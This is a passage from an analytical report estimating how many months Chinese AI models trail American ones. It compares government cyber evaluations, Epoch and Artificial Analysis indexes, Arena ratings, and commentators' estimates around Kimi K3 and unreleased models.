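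Clark (2026) reports in the AI newsletter *Import AI 465* that the institute used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, using a partly different set of tests. V4 Pro fell between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. CAISI had found V4's overall ability similar to GPT-5's, so the British result for V4 is slightly more favorable but overlaps with CAISI's.

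The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29, with Kimi K3 in between. Long tasks of this kind are closer to a real attack than narrow tests are, so the four-month figure for GLM-5.2 may understate its lag.

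The British study compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese with American ones. That matters little here, because both of the open-weight models were Chinese and the closed models they resembled were American. The more important limitation is that the study covers only cyber skills, so its figure of four to seven months should not be used as an estimate of the Chinese lag in general ability.

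### The standing in late 2026

CAISI's latest figure for a Chinese model's overall ability is still the one for GLM-5.2. In early December 2026, the newest item about a Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI publications was an assessment of the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic research post (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the assessment dates from September 17, and its main finding was that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

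Anthropic's own tests suggest a lag of roughly four to six months. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, an ability Anthropic first announced in Mythos Preview on April 7. GLM-5.3 came out four months after that announcement and almost six months after Anthropic's employees first used a version of Mythos Preview. This lag is in line with the British range, but it only measures how long it took a Chinese model to acquire the same kind of ability, and GLM-5.3 may still be less good at it.

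GLM-5.3 matched Kimi K3 in general ability, with both scoring 60 on the Artificial Analysis index on August 18, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that follows the chip industry. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the improvement in coding and agentic work entirely to that training. GLM-5.3 has probably fallen in the ranking since August, as Kimi K3 had by mid-September.

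The figures published this autumn are mixed, and none is a new measurement in months. On October 9, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, a record low, but that percentage can't be converted into months. A report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts China three to 12 months behind, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation from September. The Chinese models in the report's coding comparison, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, date from January and February, so the range describes an earlier generation. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware news analysis from November 27, Ahmed (2026) warns that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind in the future.

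The table lists the estimates by date. Where a tester named an American model similar in ability to a Chinese one but gave no lag, the table gives the number of months between the two models' release dates.

| Date | Source | What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | NIST | Three DeepSeek models and four American ones, 19 benchmarks | No figure in months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models from any country | 3 months |
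| December 12, 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking and American models, four domains | No overall figure; over 5 months on some multi-step tasks |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023, overall | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| May 1, 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek's own tests, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 2 months |
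| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | Scores from Epoch AI | Kimi K2.6 on its release day, overall | About 5 months |
| July 8, 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July 8, 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 (translation) | CNAS, as reported by Huxiu | China and the United States, early 2026 models | 3 to 12 months |
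| September 2026 | Tests by Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, building complete cyberattacks | About 4 months from announcement to release |
| November 27, 2026 | Ahmed | Possible future gap | Up to 9 months |

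## Why does the Stanford AI Index describe the gap as nearly closed?

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The main evidence is two scores from March 2026 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 1,464. The American model led by 39 points, which HAI expresses as 2.7%.

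The press repeated the conclusion, for example in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Yet measurements from the same spring put Chinese models five to eight months behind. The two results are compatible because Arena measures people's preferences in ordinary use and a percentage difference between Arena ratings has no fixed meaning.

### How votes become ratings

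A visitor to Arena types any request and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, this stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) explains how the site turns these votes into a ranking. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for rating competitors by their head-to-head results. It estimates each model's strength much as CAISI's method does, except that it compares each model with another model instead of a task. Arena reports these strengths on an Elo-type scale, where a 39-point lead means voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

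Nearly a quarter of the votes on leading models are ties, judging by how many votes drop out when Arena excludes ties from its late-2026 leaderboard. At that rate, and counting a tie as half a win for each side, Claude Opus 4.6 would win about 44 of 100 comparisons with Dola-Seed-2.0, lose 32 and tie 24. This lead is small but real, since the margins of error for leading models are mostly below ten rating points.

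### Why 2.7% has no fixed meaning

Stanford HAI's percentage is the 39-point difference divided by the Chinese model's 1,464 points. Of these two numbers, only the difference is meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as on Epoch's index. Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them resemble chess ratings, and calls this step "purely cosmetic". The table shows how the percentage would change if Arena left out the 1,000 or added it twice.

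| Scale | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 | Lead in percent | Votes for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| As published | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| With another 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |

The 2.7% lead is not a meaningful percentage because the rating scale has an arbitrary zero, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The same calculation on CAISI's scores of 1260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro would put America 57.5% ahead. Arena ratings can also be set at different levels. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with only 1,124 points, 50 points or 4.6% ahead of a version of DeepSeek-R1. If R1 had 1,400 points, the same 50-point lead would be about 3.5%.

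It makes more sense to compare the 39 points with how fast the best American score rises. In Stanford HAI's data, that score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months of progress, in line with the estimates given in months. But this conversion depends heavily on the period used. On November 22, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, only 24 more than the leader in March. At that slower rate, gaining 39 points would take more than a year.

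### What happened to the gap between 2023 and 2026

Chinese models caught up a great deal on Arena. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had over 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead means that voters would have preferred GPT-4 about 85% of the time.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the American lead at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025. The February 2025 figure compared a Google model, at 1,385 points, with a DeepSeek model, at 1,362. For the same month, the 2026 edition puts OpenAI's o1 first with 1,405 points and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400, which reduces the American lead from 23 points to five, or 0.4%.

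The change may have occurred because the newer figures use Arena's "style control", which adjusts for features such as an answer's length and formatting. Arena continues to revise its method. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in May 2026 it started counting votes from a new source and correcting for those voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left.

A five-point lead means that voters prefer the American model 50.7% of the time, so "parity" is a fair description of February 2025. By March 2026 the lead had grown to 39 points, though it was still smaller than in 2023. Stanford HAI obscures this growth by calling the gap closed. In the same list of findings, it says the gap between closed and open-weight models "reopened", although that gap was 49 points, only ten more than the US–China gap.

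### Benchmarks near their ceiling

The 2025 edition also compared the best American and Chinese scores on four standard benchmarks. These percentages are easier to interpret than Arena's because a score of zero means the model got nothing right.

| Benchmark | What it tests | American lead, end of 2023 | American lead, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
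| MMMU | Expert-level questions with images | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

The gaps shrank partly because models approached the maximum score. Suppose an American model is one unit more able than a Chinese model on an IRT scale, and a benchmark's difficulty is halfway between them. The models score 62% and 38%, a gap of 24 points. If both then improve by four units, they score 98.9% and 97.1%, and the gap falls below two points although the American model is still one unit more able. The gap on MATH shrank by almost exactly this much, so it could have shrunk even if Chinese developers had gained no ground.

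MMMU had the most room left for improvement and the largest remaining gap. The best American score rose from 59.4% to 78.2%, which implies that the best Chinese score rose from about 46% to 70%. The gap in percentage points fell by 40%, but the American model's odds of answering correctly went from about 1.7 times the Chinese model's to about 1.5 times. Chinese models therefore gained ground on MMMU, but much less than the gap in points suggests.

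Faulty questions can lower the ceiling further, because even a perfect model will not reliably match a wrong answer key. The 2026 edition cites a review that found invalid questions on all nine benchmarks it examined, from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another.

Treating these gaps as measurements of something larger can mislead analysts. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation of the two countries, averages the four gaps to get 21.7% for 2023 and 3.4% for 2024. It then sets America's "AI efficiency" at 688 and China's at 565 in 2023 and 665 in 2024. These values amount to assuming that China's AI became almost 18% more productive relative to America's in one year, but that increase depends heavily on how easy the four tests had become.

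### Bloomberg's 6% and 3%

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also publishes a percentage for the gap, which newspapers often quote. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg's figures as 9% for May 2026 and 6% for June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. The 3% that China Daily reported in October is the next figure in the same series, so it does not independently confirm the trend.

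The 3% comes from LiveBench, a benchmark whose organisers regularly replace the questions so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. According to 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese report on Bloomberg's analysis, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or just under 3% of either score. The June figure probably comes from LiveBench too, since The Next Web mentions two Chinese models' LiveBench rankings.

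LiveBench has a true zero and fresh questions, so Bloomberg's percentage is sounder than the one from Arena. The percentage still depends on how hard the questions are and on whether one counts points earned or points lost. DeepSeek's model earned 3% fewer points than Anthropic's but lost 14% more (18.9 against 16.6).

Harder tests can show a much larger gap. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%, a gap of about 88% by Bloomberg's method. But the strict pass mark exaggerates differences, much as a ceiling hides them, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed only 0.8% of the time, less often than DeepSeek's model. Neither 3% nor 88% describes the general gap between the two countries.

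### What Arena does measure

Arena's text leaderboard ranks models on "everyday chat". Many everyday requests are easy enough for any leading model to answer well, so votes depend on tone, clarity and taste. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.6 by 261 points on its tasks, but Opus 4.6 came second and GPT-5.5 fourteenth in a July 24 Arena ranking reproduced by the bank MUFG (2026). The leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to which country leads on the hardest tasks.

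The measured gap also depends on the leaderboard. Kimi K3 was tenth in that ranking, but Fortune (2026) reported the same month that another Arena benchmark placed it first, ahead of Anthropic's models. Developers may also tune models to the site. Stanford HAI cites *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which argues that companies could test variants privately and that extra Arena-style data improves results on Arena-type tests. This makes the 39 points less reliable, but because companies in either country could benefit, it doesn't show whether the true gap is larger or smaller.

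However, Arena's evidence is better than CAISI's on which models people will want to use, because its voters bring their own requests and don't know whose model they are judging. They barely distinguish the best American models from much cheaper Chinese ones. A price comparison by Arena lists Claude Fable 5 at 1,506 points and $40 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash at 1,475 points and $0.21. The American model costs 190 times as much, and voters would prefer it 54% of the time.

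Usage data are consistent with this. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that the top American systems were still more capable but that Chinese developers were increasingly winning customers on price. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, in the 30 days to early October. When models are similarly priced, small differences in quality can matter a great deal. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that among open-weight models, a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users choose the best one by default.

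An American company that delayed a release for safety could lose customers to a cheap Chinese model that already does their work almost as well, even if the company's unreleased model were months ahead on difficult tasks.

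## Why do estimates made in the same month disagree?

Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, commentators put the US–China gap at anywhere from zero to 11 months. They used different tests, ran models under different conditions and counted time from different releases. None of them could test unreleased models.

Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with one trillion for the company's previous models and 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot conceded that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. Several outsiders made bolder claims than the company did.

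### The estimates for Kimi K3

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held and that the gap was now "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The South China Morning Post's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) used the same phrase in its opening. Axios said the American lead was gone, mainly because Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding test. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* put the gap at "zero months, zero weeks".

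Other writers put the same model several months behind the US frontier. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated a lag of at least four months, with a median guess of six. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

The most detailed calculation came from scaling01, who got very different answers from two indexes.

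| Estimate | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The Algorithmic Bridge | Overall judgement | None |
| Axios | Mainly Arena rankings | None |
| Fedasiuk | Overall judgement | "A matter of weeks" |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Interconnects | Overall judgement | 3 to 5 months |
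| scaling01 | Estimated ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Estimated ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| thezvi | Overall judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| scaling01 | Forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 months |

The figure of 1.2 to 1.6 months comes from two release dates. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were released 49 and 37 days before K3, respectively. But Artificial Analysis (2026), which scored K3 at 57, called it comparable to both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on April 23. Counting GPT-5.5 as K3's equal gives a gap of at least 2.8 months, close to the 2.9 months from trend lines. So even on the index most favourable to K3, a gap of only a few weeks depends on small differences in score.

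K3 had no ECI score at launch, so scaling01 first estimated one from K3's Artificial Analysis score, using the past relationship between the two indexes, and got 158.3. When early benchmark results arrived, scaling01 used them to calculate a score of 155.5 directly. That score is between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5), which gives a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

Epoch AI's own data from September 1 support that result. K3 scores 157.3, still between the same two American models, so the range is unchanged. Interpolating between those models gives a lag of 4.9 months, and Epoch's trend line for the frontier gives 5.1. On that line, Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of roughly three to seven months. That is compatible with Lambert's and Mowshowitz's estimates, but not with a gap of weeks.

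K3's final score was higher than scaling01's estimate, but the score of Fable 5, the best American model, rose more, from 160 to 162.5. K3's deficit therefore grew from about 4.5 points to just over five.

The forward-looking estimate needs more assumptions. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's version of the index, which gave 161. The trend line for the best Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The separate, steeper trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement. Across these estimates, the 90% intervals for the gap extend from 6.6 to 14.4 months.

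These figures are much larger than the backward-looking gap partly because the count starts on April 7, more than three months before K3 came out. They also hold up against Epoch's later scores once the estimate for Mythos Preview is adjusted. If Moonshot improved on K3's 157.3 at its usual rate of 13.8 points a year, it would reach Mythos Preview's estimated 161 in late October, only 6.5 months after April 7. But that estimate probably needs to rise too, because scaling01 took Mythos Preview to be slightly stronger than Fable 5. Putting it one point above Fable 5's revised score moves the projected date to late December.

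### Which abilities the test covers

K3's standing against the best American models varies enormously from one test to another.

| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end code | 1,679 points | Fable 5: 1,631 |
| AA-Briefcase, office work with many files | 1,543 points | Fable 5: 1,574 |
| GDPval-AA v2, agentic work | 1,668 points | Fable 5: 1,760 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, expert mathematics | About 39% | Close to 90% for some models |
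| ExploitBench, cyberattacks that take full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the best |
| Simulated company network, cyber | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 for the best |

The mathematics and front-end results come from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the cyber results from the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. K3's overall score on ExploitBench was 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which the institutes judged significantly below the strongest models. K3's 48-point lead in front-end code means voters would prefer its web pages to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. In mathematics, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. An analyst would therefore find no gap by looking only at web pages, but a gap of more than seven months by looking only at hard mathematics.

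An index combines such results, so the gap it shows depends on which benchmarks it includes. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short coding problems, where K3 is strong, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 therefore treats that index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general capability, and prefers the ECI because the ECI estimates how difficult each benchmark is. But the ECI also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Those behind the preliminary score of 155.5 included two sets of FrontierMath problems, a competition mathematics test and chess puzzles, while only two tested long practical tasks. That mix may explain why the score was almost two points lower than Epoch's later one.

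The right mix of benchmarks depends on the purpose. A general index understates the gap for someone worried about cyberattacks, while mathematics and cyber scores could overstate it for someone worried that China will automate AI research. scaling01 found that K3, the best Chinese model, matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes the low-level code that lets AI programs run efficiently on graphics chips. Researchers need such code for their experiments, so K3 had no measurable lag in this one part of AI development.

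Even on a single test, the scoring rule can change how large a lead looks. thezvi reports that K3 led the Harvey LAB-AA benchmark by a wide margin in the share of tasks on which it met every criterion, but by only 94.6% to 93.6% in the share of individual criteria met.

### Training towards public tests

If Chinese developers train for well-known benchmarks more than American developers do, public tests make the gap look smaller than it is. Mowshowitz suspects this is true of K3 but expects the effect to be modest.

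The trends on the two indexes partly support the suspicion. scaling01 finds that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, and would overtake them in late 2027 if current trends continue. On the ECI, the trend lines never cross. A ceiling on the Artificial Analysis index could produce the same pattern, because American models started closer to the maximum score, but Moonshot and Z.ai still showed faster peak progress after scaling01 corrected for this. There are other possible explanations, since copying a known direction may be easier than finding a new one, distillation may help, and scaling01 had picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese developers.

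Private tests are a better check, and K3 did well on one of them. Artificial Analysis keeps all the tasks in AA-Briefcase secret, and its *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second only to Fable 5, 727 points above Moonshot's earlier K2.6. Moonshot could not have trained on those questions, so the result rules out memorised answers. But it could have trained on similar office work, so the score may still reflect a narrow focus on popular kinds of task.

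K3 compared less well in private security tests. According to Mowshowitz, one tester placed K3 a tier below GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with GPT-5.5. Another, who goes by s1r1us, found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his tests, although Grok 4.5 scores more than three points lower than K3 on the ECI. These were informal reports from the first days after launch, and s1r1us warned that his results might be specific to his own tasks.

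Users' impressions also suggested a gap of months. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, judged K3 about equal in agentic coding to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which were then 3.5 to 6.5 months old. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, but Ball also called K3 very good and denied that distillation could explain its performance.

### Token budgets and test conditions

A model usually does better when it uses more tokens on a problem. Moonshot ran all its published K3 benchmarks at maximum effort, which Mowshowitz notes typically takes many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. Comparing K3 at maximum effort with an American model at an ordinary setting therefore understates the gap.

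Accounting for cost and time can change the measured gap. On the full Artificial Analysis index, K3 cost $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8. On AA-Briefcase, where it did very well, it cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. A user with a fixed budget or a deadline would find K3 further behind on that kind of work than its score suggests.

Estimates can also overstate the gap. Several of the American records on the ECI belong to OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use extra computing power for each answer. Without them, the last American record below K3 would be GPT-5.4, from March 5, and the first above it would be GPT-5.5, from April 23. The gap would then be 2.8 to 4.4 months instead of 4.4 to 5.3. Including the Pro models makes sense when measuring what American developers can do at any price, but it makes the gap look too large when comparing the two countries'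 ordinary products.

A low limit on tokens can also hide a gap, because weaker models often keep up at first and then get stuck. Mowshowitz quotes the British institute's finding that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the simulated company network with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. A test that stopped at step 7 would have found no gap. The full run placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, whereas the institute's narrow cyber tests had put GLM-5.2 only about four months behind. K3's average of step 17 comes from runs of up to 100 million tokens, far more than most benchmarks allow.

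Safeguards also complicate the comparison. American developers add filters and train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so an outsider who tests a public version may be measuring how often it refuses rather than what it can do. On OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, K3 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude's Opus models, but Fable 5 refused most of the questions. The British and American institutes avoided this problem by testing the American models with their safeguards switched off. Testers without that access will tend to underestimate the gap in sensitive subjects.

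K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. The estimates for the other models draw on a broader set of tests, so K3's has a wider margin of error and could be biased in either direction.

Hosting causes another error, and this one probably overstates the gap. Companies other than the developer often run open-weight models, and some run them badly. A tester who picks a poor service will underrate the Chinese model. In August, Artificial Analysis launched an index of how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each hosting service preserves.

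Finally, testers change their tests. K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 57 in July to 60 in mid-August, probably because the company had updated the index on August 6, partly by replacing the models that grade the answers. A larger revision followed in the autumn. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the new version gives 60% of the weight to non-public questions, and that the best Chinese model on it in early December was MiniMax-M4, with 47. K3 must therefore score 47 or less on the new version, at least ten points below its July score. Because the test changed, July and December scores can't be meaningfully compared.

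### Release dates

In Epoch's scores, the backward-looking gap drops abruptly when a better Chinese model comes out. In the table, the gap starts with the first American model that scored more than one point above the best Chinese model.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | First American model clearly ahead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 18 | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 5.9 months |
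| May 19 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 5.2 months |
| July 15 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 7.1 months |
| July 16 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| September 1 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5, 2026 | 5.9 months |

On July 15, the day before K3's launch, the gap was almost exactly seven months, Epoch AI's long-run average. The next day it was 2.7 months shorter. An estimate of seven months made on July 15 and an estimate of four months made on July 16 could therefore both have been right. By September 1 the gap had grown back to almost six months, but Epoch had not yet scored GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August and which might have narrowed the gap again.

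The size of the July drop is uncertain. K3 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. If it had scored a quarter of a point more, the two would have counted as equal, and the gap would have been 2.8 months, measured from the release of GPT-5.5 in April.

The gap looks larger than usual just before a Chinese launch and smallest just after one, which is when commentators write most about it. thezvi sees the same pattern in the reaction to DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, shortly before a series of American releases. He writes that within two weeks it was clear that American developers were still ahead.

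American launches affect rankings and the gap in points more than they affect the backward-looking gap in months. Axios acknowledged in July that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 might restore some of the American lead. Opus 5 arrived eight days after K3, and Epoch scored it at 161.6, above K3 but slightly below Fable 5, so it pushed K3 down the rankings without changing the frontier or K3's lag behind it. Later releases did widen the gap in points. Huxiu reported that the best American score on the new Artificial Analysis index rose by seven points in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose by one, which increased the American lead from 12 points to 18.

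Some July estimates didn't include K3. The British institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills covered models released before K3, and the Bloomberg figure of 6% that ChinaTechNews.com carried on July 23 described June. Comparing these with estimates for K3 means comparing different generations of Chinese models.

Release dates also don't account for the time developers spend on safety tests. A company that finishes a model in March and tests it until May appears two months slower than one that releases immediately. scaling01 thinks American companies test much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add another month to the real gap.

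### Unreleased models

All these measurements compare released models, or at least announced ones. The gap between the strongest models that each country has actually built depends on how long companies hold them back:

gap between best existing models = gap between released models + American holding time − Chinese holding time

The measured gap is correct if both sides hold their models for two months before release. But if American developers hold theirs for three months and Chinese developers release immediately, a measured gap of five months is really eight.

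Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, which gives one known holding time. Counting from February hardly changes K3's backward-looking gap, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which also beats K3, nine days after February 24. But the forward-looking gap grows from about 9–11 months to about 10–12. scaling01 used the April announcement date because the February version may have differed from the announced one and the internal dates of other models are unknown.

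By August Anthropic had another strong model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that employees used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company also said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never plans to sell, so an unreleased model does not by itself show a large hidden lead.

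OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities. In September it announced that a broad release was near, but it limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Ordinary customers could then buy the model, but outside testers without special access could not measure everything it could do.

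The strongest evidence of a large hidden lead came in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen anonymous sources, said that both companies had models "far more powerful" than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. It also said that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees who fear a technology may overrate it, but there is public evidence too. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

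Mills gives no scores, so nobody can convert "far more powerful" into months. On Epoch's scale, where one point represents about 26 days of progress at the frontier, an internal model five points better than the best public one would add more than four months to the American lead, about as much as the whole measured gap on the day K3 came out. No other source of error discussed here could plausibly be that large.

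Much less is known about Chinese developers' unreleased models. Alibaba did announce one, Qwen 3.8, within days of K3's launch. Its largest version came out on August 2 and scored 156.4 on Epoch's index, almost a point below K3, so in that case the unreleased model was not ahead of the public one. K3's training data reportedly runs to early 2026, so Moonshot cannot have held the finished model for more than about half a year and may have held it for only a few weeks. Mowshowitz says DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it could, before fixing flaws that its own paper described.

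These cases suggest that Chinese companies have held models only briefly before releasing them, but there are few cases, and companies are least likely to talk about the models they hide. Anthropic's policy paper reported signs that Chinese developers had begun to withhold their strongest models. Lambert, who has visited several of the companies, says outsiders have very limited measurements of their computing power and data. scaling01 points out that by July no Chinese model had produced a scientific breakthrough, which would be surprising if one matched the best American systems. This is weak evidence about hidden models, because a company could keep such a result quiet or use its computing power for something else.

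The gap between publicly released models understates the American lead unless Chinese developers hold back their models for as long as American developers do. scaling01 thinks this explains most of K3's apparent catch-up, since Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their next models over cyber and other risks. If so, American restraint in releasing models helped produce the narrow gap that critics then cited as a reason to avoid restraint. A company that delays only the release can still use the stronger model for research.

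## What have company leaders and officials claimed, and how well do their figures hold up?

Company leaders and officials who put a number on the gap mostly say that Chinese models are three to 12 months behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the lag was five to nine months when they spoke. Most of the claims are therefore roughly right, although some gave ranges so wide that they were almost certain to include the correct figure. The clear exception is Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and has favoured the figure "nanoseconds".

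### Where the figures come from

Some of the best-known claims changed as people repeated them. Huang's claim that China is nanoseconds behind America began as a remark on the investment podcast BG2 in autumn 2025. Business Today (2025) reported it as a statement about China's semiconductor technology, while PC Gamer took it to cover both AI and chipmaking. On November 5, Huang told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race". He softened this the same day, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). By then the claim was about AI in general. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips, which is hard to reconcile with the podcast remark as Business Today reported it.

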